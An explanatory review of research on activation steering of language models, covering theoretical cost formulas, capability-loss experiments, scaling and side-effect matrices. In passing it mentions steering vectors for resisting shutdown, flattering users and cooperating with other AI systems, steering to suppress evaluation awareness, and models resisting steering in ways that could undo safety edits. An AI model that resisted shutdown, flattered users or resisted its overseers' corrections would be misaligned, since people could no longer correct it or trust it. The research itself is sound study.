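*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the quadratic penalty for steering by assuming perfect training, meaning that the model has learned the probabilities in its training text exactly. The theorem concerns a simplified model in which each context has its own freely adjustable activation, and a single table of weights turns activations into next-token scores. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the steering vector is the usual difference between two average activations.

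In this model, steering with strength m multiplies the probability of each token by e^(mM) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. M measures how much more probable the token is in the examples that show the behavior than in those that don't, on a logarithmic scale. For small m,

cost ≈ ½ m² × (variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the tokens that might come next, then averaged over contexts.

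In this example, a restaurant review continues with either "great" or "awful", and a vector for cheerfulness has M = 1 for "great" and M = −1 for "awful". The model gives each word a probability of one half. The table shows the loss if those probabilities are correct, and if 60% of such reviews continue with "great" instead.

| Steering strength | Probability of "great" | Loss if half are "great" | Loss if 60% are "great" |
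|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 0.698 | 0.678 |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.713 | 0.673 |
| 0.4 | 69.0% | 0.771 | 0.691 |

If the model's predictions were right, the loss rises by 0.005, 0.020 and 0.078, roughly quadrupling each time the steering strength doubles, while the probability of "great" rises almost in proportion to the strength. If the model gave "great" too low a probability, weak steering corrects the error and lowers the loss. The proof uses the fact that, as steering begins, the loss changes at a rate equal to the average M the model predicts minus the average M in the data. Perfect training makes these averages equal, so the initial slope is zero. With imperfect training, weak steering can improve scores it wasn't aimed at, as it has in some experiments.

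The variance is zero only when M is the same for every possible next token, in which case steering doesn't change the probabilities. So a perfect predictor of this kind can't change its behavior on the training texts without increasing its loss on them. A change that doesn't increase this loss has to concern texts that training did not include, which again means changed conditions.

Real models violate most of these assumptions, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured the loss of eleven language models on a million tokens of web text while steering them toward concepts such as joy and depression. Loss plotted against steering strength was U-shaped around zero. They conclude that steering "always hurts global performance". This is a fair description of average loss on web text with these vectors, but it is too strong as a general law, because the theorem requires perfect training and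 particular tasks can improve even when average loss rises. The quadratic form holds only near zero, and the loss leveled off at high strengths.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same half-variance formula to choose steering vectors that disturb a model as little as possible. Here the formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's probabilities are from the unsteered model's. This divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum even if the model was badly trained. A quadratic rise in divergence is therefore no evidence that training was optimal, though a quadratic rise in loss is at least some evidence. The approximation is accurate only for weak steering, and the true divergence at high strengths may be larger or smaller.

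### Theorems on alignment and helpfulness

Two years earlier, in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved two theorems that people often summarize as a linear gain in alignment and a quadratic drop in helpfulness. The proofs don't use a minimum, although the summary resembles the result for one.

They measure alignment as the probability of an answer with the desired behavior minus the probability of one without it, so it runs from −1 to 1. Their alignment theorem has two assumptions. The change that steering causes in the model's last activation must grow in proportion to the steering strength. That change must also separate good answers from bad ones, raising the score of every good answer above that of every bad one by at least a fixed margin per unit of change. Then, if A₀ is the alignment without steering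 and m the strength,

alignment ≥ tanh(km + arctanh A₀)

where k depends on the margin and on how strongly the vector affects the last activation. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises almost in a straight line through its middle and flattens near 1. A model that almost never shows the behavior starts on the flat part at the other end, so it needs a larger push before anything much happens. With enough steering the guarantee comes as close to 1 as one likes. A weaker version of the theorem tolerates some bad answers on the wrong side, up to a limited strength.

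The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of separation, which comes close to assuming that the vector has its intended effect. The theorem then gives the rate.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the behavior. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that steering disturbs the scores of the most probable answers at random, with no preference for correct ones. If P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, then for most questions

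helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) a (1 + c²m²/2))

where c measures the strength of the disturbance and a, which is at most one half, depends on how the wrong answers' probability is divided between those that gain on the correct answer and those that fall behind it. "Most" means a probability of 1 − 2/T when T answers are in play. That is 80% for ten answers but only half for four, and Wolf and colleagues handle the remaining cases separately.

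A disturbance that favors no answer on average can still do harm. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong ones have 10% each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 relative to the correct one and lowers the other by 0.5. Each answer's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the first wrong answer's weight grows from 0.10 to 0.165 while the second's shrinks only to 0.061. The correct answer's probability drops to 78.0%. With changes of 1 instead of 0.5, it drops to 72.2%, so doubling the disturbance roughly quadruples the harm. If both wrong answers' scores had happened to fall by 0.5, the correct answer's probability would have risen to 86.8%.

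This explanation does not depend on how the model was trained. Random disturbance would also harm a poorly trained model, provided that it usually preferred the correct answer. So the helpfulness theorem does not derive the loss of helpfulness from training being optimal, and it can't explain why training had not already made the edit. It also does not apply to a vector that systematically favors correct answers, which is what someone who steers for truthfulness hopes to find. Wolf and colleagues suggest that ordinary further training need not disturb other abilities in this way, since it takes many small steps on several behaviors instead of one large step on one.

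The bound is also loose at low strengths. The next table uses k = 1, an initial alignment of −0.5, an initial helpfulness of 0.80, a = 0.45 and c = 0.5.

| Steering strength | Alignment is at least | Helpfulness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

At a strength of 2, the theorem's upper bound on helpfulness is 0.86, above the model's initial 0.80. The theorem doesn't prove any loss until the strength passes about 3.1. More generally, since a is at most one half, the bound can't fall below the initial helpfulness until cm exceeds about 1.4. The parabola near zero describes the bound, and the model's actual performance could follow a different curve below it. The gap between the two is small only for questions that the model nearly always answered correctly.

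Wolf and colleagues tested the theorems mainly on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, with some runs on Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The team computed vectors from 128 pairs of contrasting texts and used them to make the untuned models refuse harmful requests and reject racist statements, and to make the chat models do the opposite. Alignment followed the S-shaped curve. On multiple-choice questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science, the probability of a correct answer peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions toward one in four, the rate expected from guessing. Performance at writing programs behaved similarly.

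In the main experiments, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn alignment from negative to positive while helpfulness was still fairly high. In the fitted curves, c was between 0.33 and 0.66, so the theorem alone proves little or no loss of helpfulness at that strength. The evidence for a loss there comes from the measurements. The team also checked the assumption about random disturbance directly. Among the ten most probable answers to a question, the changes in score relative to the correct answer had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, whose width grew in proportion to the strength. The alignment theorem was less accurate numerically. Direct measurement gave a k of 0.1 to 0.4, but fitting the curves required a k of 0.5 to 3. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to measuring k over the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behavior happened in a narrower part of it.

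### Costs from overlapping features

The term "random disturbance" describes the damage more than it explains it. One possible source of the disturbance is superposition, because it makes features overlap.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a formula, based on overlap, for how much ability a model loses when developers make it safer. Young assumes that safety is one direction in the activations and that each capability is another. For a single capability, the tax rate is the square of the overlap between the two directions (the cosine of the angle between them). An edit that leaves the capability unchanged can still achieve √(1 − rate) of the largest safety gain possible with an unrestricted edit of the same size. With an overlap of 0.2, the rate is 0.04 and the edit keeps 98% of the gain, compared with 60% at an overlap of 0.8.

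Some overlap exists because two concepts are related in the data, and a larger model would have it too. The rest comes from packing many features into limited space. If the directions for unrelated capabilities are random, 100 of them in activations of 4,000 numbers add about 100/4,000 = 0.025 to the rate, and doubling the length of the activations halves this. Young suggests using model size to tell the two causes apart. A tax that shrinks in larger models comes from crowding, while one that levels off reflects a real connection between the concepts.

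These results follow from the assumptions, but the name "tax" is a little misleading. Squaring the overlap removes its sign, so a high rate means that safety can't change without capability changing too, for better or worse. If the two directions coincide, Young's formula makes safety and capability rise together. The theory also applies only if the capability has a nonzero slope at the current weights. If training had already made that capability as good as it could be, the slope would be zero and there would be no direction to overlap with. Young's formula therefore suits single skills that training traded off against one another, like law and programming above, better than the total that training optimized.

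Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use overlap to design a method of steering, which they call COAST. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in the readings of all features other than the target. If h is the original activation and x the steered one,

collateral damage = (x − h) · Σ(x − h)

where Σ is a weighting matrix, a table that makes changes in some directions count for more than others. COAST looks for the x with the least collateral damage among those that have the same length as h and a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction.

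Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the team can't compute the ideal Σ. They considered using the directions from a sparse autoencoder, but that would require training one for every model and layer, and the simple version doesn't account for features that tend to occur together. Instead, they run ordinary text through the model and average the product of each pair of numbers in its activations. The resulting table gives more weight to directions that the model uses often and strongly.

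For example, let the activation be (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the target direction (1, 0, 0), and suppose that squared changes to the second number count 100 times as much as squared changes to the other two. The editor wants an alignment of 0.6. Rotating the activation straight toward the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with collateral damage of 0.36 + 100 × 0.0144 + 0.0256 ≈ 1.83. The activation (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) has the same length and alignment, but its damage is only about 0.43 because it leaves the second number unchanged and reduces the third instead. As with the two weights at the start, the less damaging edit avoids the direction in which changes count most.

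Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their search, which moves continuously instead of in steps, finds the activation with the least collateral damage. That activation may not be the one that best preserves the model's abilities, because the measure counts every change as damage, even one that helps. As evidence that the two are linked, they report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But they compared points from different steering strengths as well as different methods. Almost anything that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy, so this doesn't show that Σ identifies the right directions to avoid.

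On four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a fixed vector when both methods produced the target behavior equally often. Most of that advantage apparently has little to do with Σ. When all directions count equally, COAST reduces to a simpler method called Slerp, which rotates the activation straight toward the target, as in the example.

| Model | Target behavior, Slerp | Target behavior, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
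|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The figures are averages over a range of strengths, on benchmarks of about 100 questions each. COAST was slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but the overall differences are small and go both ways. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Slerp won in some cases because the search steps were too large. Slerp and COAST both preserve the activation's length and adjust the size of the push to each activation. These two properties probably account for most of their advantage over a fixed vector. If so, much of the avoidable damage comes from making activations abnormal, and less from disturbing particular features.

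### Costs from activations outside the usual range

In the toy example of politeness, strong steering both disturbed an overlapping feature and produced values that no example had contained. Xu and colleagues emphasize the second effect, abnormal activations. They assume that the activations for inputs a model handles well lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible activations. The later layers learned to work with activations near this surface. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the surface.

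They also assume that the later layers' ability to use an activation, which they call validity, declines with distance from the surface. For positive strengths, their formula is

validity = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the line comes closest to the surface, and L and p set how gradually validity falls. Utility, their measure of coherent and relevant writing, depends on the strength only through validity. The preference for the target concept also gets a direct push in proportion to m, but validity multiplies that push.

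With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. If the push equals the strength, multiplying it by validity gives effects of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Past a certain point, stronger steering weakens even the behavior it was meant to produce. A formula based only on overlap could not explain this reversal, because it makes every reading change in proportion to the strength.

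Neither assumption has been proved. Xu and colleagues support them by fitting the formulas to their measurements on two models. The curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings and 83% in the worst. The fit is close, but the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers once negative strengths get their own values. The fits also don't use a measured distance from any surface. Many other smooth curves with a hump would probably fit as well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that very large or diverse models may not have such a tidy surface.

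The account doesn't depend on training having found a minimum, either. If m₀ is not zero, validity can be highest at some moderate strength, and a suitable edit doesn't reduce validity. Someone who accepts the account could hope for vectors that follow the surface. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to strengthen a preference while keeping both the wanted and the unwanted answers probable. On a test that combined the target concept, instruction following and fluency, these vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models, compared with 1.06 and 1.00 for vectors computed by subtracting averages. This shows that a better choice of direction helps, but it would also help if overlap were the problem.

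Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt. Standard language models rescale each activation to a fixed size before further processing, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else in the activation. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy put words such as "happiness" and "laughter" among the most probable next tokens. The loss eventually levels off because, once the prompt has no effect on the output, a stronger vector can't reduce that effect further. The proof doesn't establish the strength at which ordinary steering becomes harmful.

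Overlap and abnormal activations call for different remedies. If a vector harms arithmetic because it overlaps with a feature that arithmetic needs, weakly subtracting the vector should help arithmetic about as much as adding it hurts. If the harm comes from pushing activations outside their usual range, both adding and subtracting should hurt. In that case, further training with the vector in place might also remove the harm by teaching the later layers to handle the shifted activations. Training would then have missed the improvement because it never adapted those layers to the edit.

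## Steering experiments that measure loss of capability

Researchers have to measure the strength at which steering makes a particular model noticeably worse, because the formulas above don't give it. On the same benchmark, the measured losses range from almost none to nearly 18 percentage points.

### Steering within a loss budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on capability loss in advance and then looked for the largest change in behavior within that limit. The experiment used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and steering vectors computed by subtracting one average from another. The vectors covered seven behaviors: flattering the user, refusing requests, making things up, accepting correction, resisting shutdown, preferring immediate rewards and cooperating with other AI systems. Adding a vector should strengthen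 its behavior and subtracting it should weaken it, so there were 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases, all tested with the same steps.

1. Raj gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior, and recorded the probability of that answer. The layer where steering changed this probability most became the layer for all later tests.
2. At that layer, Raj tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in each direction and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.
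3. For budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, Raj picked the strength that changed the behavior most while staying within the budget on all three benchmarks. If no strength did both, the choice was zero, meaning no steering.
4. Raj then froze the choice and tested it on new questions, for both the behavior and the benchmarks.

Without the last step, the method would favor strengths that had merely been lucky on the first set of questions.

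| Loss budget | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed both retests | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The chosen vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points in the first test and 12.4 points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the behavior. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases passed the behavior retest, but only nine passed the benchmark retest.

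In 32 of the 56 cases, the 1-point budget allowed no steering at all, partly for statistical reasons. Raj required the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval, not just the measured loss, to stay within the budget. If steering corrected 50 of 1,500 answers and spoiled 50 others, accuracy would stay the same, but the interval would extend about 1.3 points below zero and the rule would reject a harmless edit. Raj acknowledges that noise may explain some of the failures. The search also tried no strength below 0.5, so the failures don't contradict the prediction that harm shrinks with the square of the strength.

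Noise may also account for some of the differences between models. At the 1-point budget, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 steered cases passing both retests, while none of Llama 2's 3 did. At 3 points, Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14.

### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj next measured two abilities that the 3-point budget had not protected, using the strengths chosen at that budget. In predicting Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, rose by an average of 6.63%, equivalent to an increase of about 0.064 in the loss. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems for which the model writes out a solution, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points.

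The GSM8K result is less certain than it looks because Raj used only 64 questions from the benchmark. If steering turned ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, the score would drop by 9.4 points, but the confidence interval would run from about −21 to +2. With intervals this wide, it is unsurprising that only 14 of the 56 cases had a decline clearly distinguishable from zero. The average over all the cases is better evidence, but they all used the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative selection would have affected every case.

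A mathematics problem probably gives steering more opportunities to do harm than a multiple-choice question, which needs only one decision, because a written solution needs many tokens and Raj added the vector at each one. If steering caused a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it would ruin about 10% of ten-step solutions. Raj didn't test this explanation, but found that larger pushes, relative to the usual length of the activations, tended to go with larger losses on both tests.

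In free writing, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of 24 answers within 4,096 tokens when its tendency to refuse was turned down, and 5 of 24 when its tendency to make things up was turned up. A developer who looked only at the three protected benchmarks would have missed both this and the loss in mathematics. A broader set of tests, such as the SteerScope benchmark, makes such an oversight less likely but can't rule it out.

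### Larger losses when steering features

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a large loss on MMLU itself. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit. The tool generates examples with and without the requested quality, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes the strengths of those features. The team tried 14 requests on 171 questions, three from each MMLU subject, and told the models to reason in writing before answering. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded how coherent the answers were and how well they fulfilled the request.

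| Average result | Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 3.3 70B, unsteered | Llama 3.3 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Requested behavior, out of 5 | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |

The damage varied greatly by request. In the smaller model, accuracy was still 60.8% when the request was to be concise, but it fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give, when the request was to be educational. Some of this may reflect lost formatting more than lost knowledge, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong. Ordinary instructions in the prompt left accuracy at 66.2% and 86.9%, so asking for these styles doesn't by itself make the models less accurate. But the instructions also changed the style less than steering did.

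Sprejer and colleagues call the tradeoff "fundamental" in their abstract, but a test of one tool at its default strength can't establish that. They acknowledge in their conclusion that other settings or methods might do better. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Auto Steer. The model never refused a benchmark question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the drop.

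In an older experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a medical research test, changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so noise could have hidden a small loss within the range.

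Even within that range, steering had other side effects. One feature responds to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration shifted them by only 3.9%. The most promising feature, which concerned weighing multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test without reducing accuracy on it. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

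### Why other studies find little loss

Raj used a method from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that it did minimal harm to general abilities. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat with seven vectors at strengths of 1 and −1. They reduced each MMLU question to two options and measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct one. This was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

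These changes look small partly because of the scale. Guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 better than guessing, and the largest drop removed nearly half of that advantage. That drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is the change most editors would want to make. But the score is an average probability, so it would also fall if the model became less confident, even if it still gave the right answer the highest probability every time.

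Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, used the same two-option format to test a method for protecting private examples by adding noise to steering vectors. Llama 2 7B scored between 57.9% and 66.0% across three kinds of vector, and 63.6% without steering. Adding an ordinary refusal vector lowered the score by about 4 points in both this experiment and the earlier one.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in this group for a harmless vector. The researchers trained their vectors to make preferred answers more probable. On 1,710 MMLU questions, Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% without steering and from 45.4% to 46.0% with it, at strengths of 1 and −1. However, the test covered only four vectors, for traits such as seeking power or wealth, which the researchers presumed unrelated to knowledge. A strength of 1 was also mild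 for at least one of them. When asked whether it would like to be President of the United States, the model avoided the question at a strength of 1 and eagerly said yes at 2.

| Study | Strength | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | 1 or −1 | Choose between two answers | From 63% to between 57% and 65% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1 or −1 | Answer ordinary MMLU questions | From 45.9% to between 45.4% and 46.0% |
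| Sprejer and colleagues, 8B model | Tool's default | Reason in writing, then choose | From 64.1% to 46.3% |
| Raj, mathematics test | Up to 2, within the 3-point budget | Write out a solution | Down 10.2 points on average |

The strengths in these rows aren't directly comparable, because vectors and activations differ in length between experiments. The rows also differ in both strength and task, so the table can't separate their effects, but two of the experiments varied only one of them. Anthropic varied the strength on a fixed benchmark, and accuracy collapsed outside a middle range. Raj changed the benchmark while keeping the vectors and strengths fixed, and edits chosen because they did little harm on multiple-choice questions did much more harm on mathematics. So an edit that causes little loss on MMLU at a strength of 1 may still cause a serious loss at a higher strength or on longer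 tasks.

One apparent loss of capability at low steering strength is mostly an artifact of the measurement. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) reported that steering Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1 worsened perplexity on almost all topics. They lacked correct answers for the test questions, so they measured how probable the steered model found the unsteered model's answers. Nearly any change in behavior makes those answers less probable, including an improvement.

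These experiments are also a rough test of what causes the harm. If the cause is overlap, adding and subtracting a vector should have opposite effects, whereas abnormal activations should make both harmful. For six of the seven vectors that Panickssery and colleagues tried, one direction lowered the MMLU score and the other raised it slightly, which looks more like overlap. But the drops were mostly larger than the gains, as expected if both causes contributed. At the much higher strengths in Anthropic's experiment, both directions did harm. Overlap may therefore matter more for weak steering and abnormal activations for strong steering, although the two experiments used different models and methods.

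### Steering larger models

A usable steering strength is high enough to produce the behavior and low enough to avoid unacceptable harm. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that this range will shrink to nothing. As models get better at understanding their own text, they may recover from weak steering, while strong steering will still make them incoherent. The post's main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because researchers steer models to suppress it.

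To test the prediction, the author had Claude run an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, which were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. Claude computed a steering vector from the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. It counted how many answers contained "owl" at each steering strength and tested the models on five simple programming questions. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so this vector had no usable strength for them.

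This is a very small test. The author added only two more factual questions, about geography and planets, and ran them only on the three smallest models. The usable range again shrank as models got larger, though the planet question was easier to steer than the others. One commenter compared the method to "14th-century surgery" and suggested that pushing in a straight line may work poorly on the more complex activations of larger models. Another recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. This second commenter had developed a method that works through the structure of the weights, and had seen no clear limit in Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The author replied that the post was meant to point out the problem rather than solve it, and that having to keep inventing better methods would itself be a worse position to be in.

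The author also suspected that larger models recall facts more robustly, which could explain the result without any special resistance to steering. Suppose a small model picks "falcon" over "owl" with 90% probability and a large one with 99.9%. Steering adds to the log-odds, which are 2.2 for the small model and 6.9 for the large one, so the same kind of vector would have to be about three times as strong to change the large model's answer. The test also steered the models toward a false statement, which training had penalized, so it is weak evidence about edits that would improve a model.

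Evidence from other models is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering affected refusal less in larger models. The fitted curve gives a peak effect of about 0.21 with 7 billion parameters, 0.09 with 13 billion and 0.08 with 70 billion. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so its close fit is not evidence that its shape is right. Ali and colleagues didn't measure capability loss, so the result doesn't show whether the usable range shrank. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If so, training had already made most of the improvement.

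If steering at a given strength has a weaker effect on a larger model, that model may only need a higher strength. Hao and colleagues could increase the target behavior with strengths up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and up to about 6 in the 70B version. The peak effect was the same, and the larger model stayed coherent at higher strengths. On MMLU, however, with vectors computed from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the larger model scored 8.4% below its unsteered level, while the smaller model scored 3.7% above its own. In the Auto Steer results, the larger model lost less than the smaller one, 12 points compared with 18.

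The outcome also depends on what people use steering for. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness worked poorly in models with more than 7 billion parameters, because they increasingly replied that they had no comment. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem, and steering then improved truthfulness in models with up to 65 billion parameters. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of mostly 1% to 3% on reading and common-sense tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and with Llama 3.3 70B. These results count against the idea that steering stops helping above a certain model size, but they measure only the intended improvement, not the side effects. The largest models in these comparisons date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

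### Models that recover from steering

The prediction of a shrinking range depends partly on models learning to resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked directly for such resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability while steering them toward an unrelated concept. For each concept, they adjusted the steering strength until first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Another model graded the answers and identified where the steered model explicitly started over.

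In one answer, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. It started over in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved this way in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 trials. The 70B model differs from the others in its training as well as its size, so McKenzie and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size alone. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the figures exclude answers that returned to the subject without one.

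The model can recover without detecting the steering itself, evidently just by reading the irrelevant text. When the team gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, the copy started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's, so the steering continued to do harm after the model had started over.

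The steered model stayed on the subject better after it had corrected itself. With steering still applied, its writing scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after its own correction. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from having relevant text to continue. The rest might come from the correction's particular wording or from a process inside the model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while doing the same to random features didn't reduce recovery.

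A sentence in the prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it recovered in 14.8% of answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but a restart was no more likely to improve the answer.

Steering can still work in many cases when models recover at these rates. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, just below those that ruined the first attempt, and it followed text that was plainly about the wrong subject. A vector that makes answers shorter or less flattering wouldn't usually produce such an obvious error. If recovery became common, it could protect a model against someone who tampered with its activations, but it could also undo steering that developers had added for safety.

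## Steering experiments that measure changes in other behaviors

Steering can change how a model treats its users without changing its benchmark scores. The model might hedge less, give more unrequested advice or refuse more often, and a multiple-choice exam would not detect these changes. For example, steering with Anthropic's abortion feature also shifted answers about immigration. Researchers have to measure many behaviors at once to find out how common such side effects are.

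### A matrix of side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models. The behaviors include using analogies, writing tests for code, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each model, the team built a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured behavior.

1. They computed a steering vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used it only if it reliably changed its own behavior.
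2. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths that didn't produce garbled text and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
3. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts included vague requests ("Book me a flight"), programming problems, messages from angry customers and borderline requests, so that each behavior had an occasion to appear.
4. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
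5. For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the scores at different strengths. They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range.

Suppose a humor vector has a usable range from −1 to 1, and the empathy score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 over this range. The slope is 0.2 and the width is 2, so the entry for humor's effect on empathy is 0.4. An entry counted as a side effect only if it passed a statistical test that corrected for the thousands of comparisons.

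| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average side effects per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a small control experiment, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. So the side effects depend on the direction of the vectors, not just their size. The number of side effects also varied with the behavior being steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

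Most of this variety comes from a few patterns. In each model, a single axis from elaborate to terse answers explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that pushed toward the elaborate end raised initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together, and lowered punchiness and brevity. Length itself accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. The 67 scores weren't all measuring the same thing either, because in unsteered answers the strongest pattern explained at most 10% of the variance. Perhaps many of the vectors contain the same push toward saying more, since a prompt that expresses a behavior often asks the model to add something. If so, this shared impurity could account for many apparently separate side effects, but not all of them, because about half were mostly independent of the axis.

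The scores are less certain than the statistics suggest. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But one researcher also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, by correcting a language model's draft ratings, and the judge met the team's standard of agreement on only four behaviors. Those four included empathy and the use of analogies, but not initiative or giving examples, which are involved in most of the largest side effects.

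### Side effects that depend on which behavior is steered

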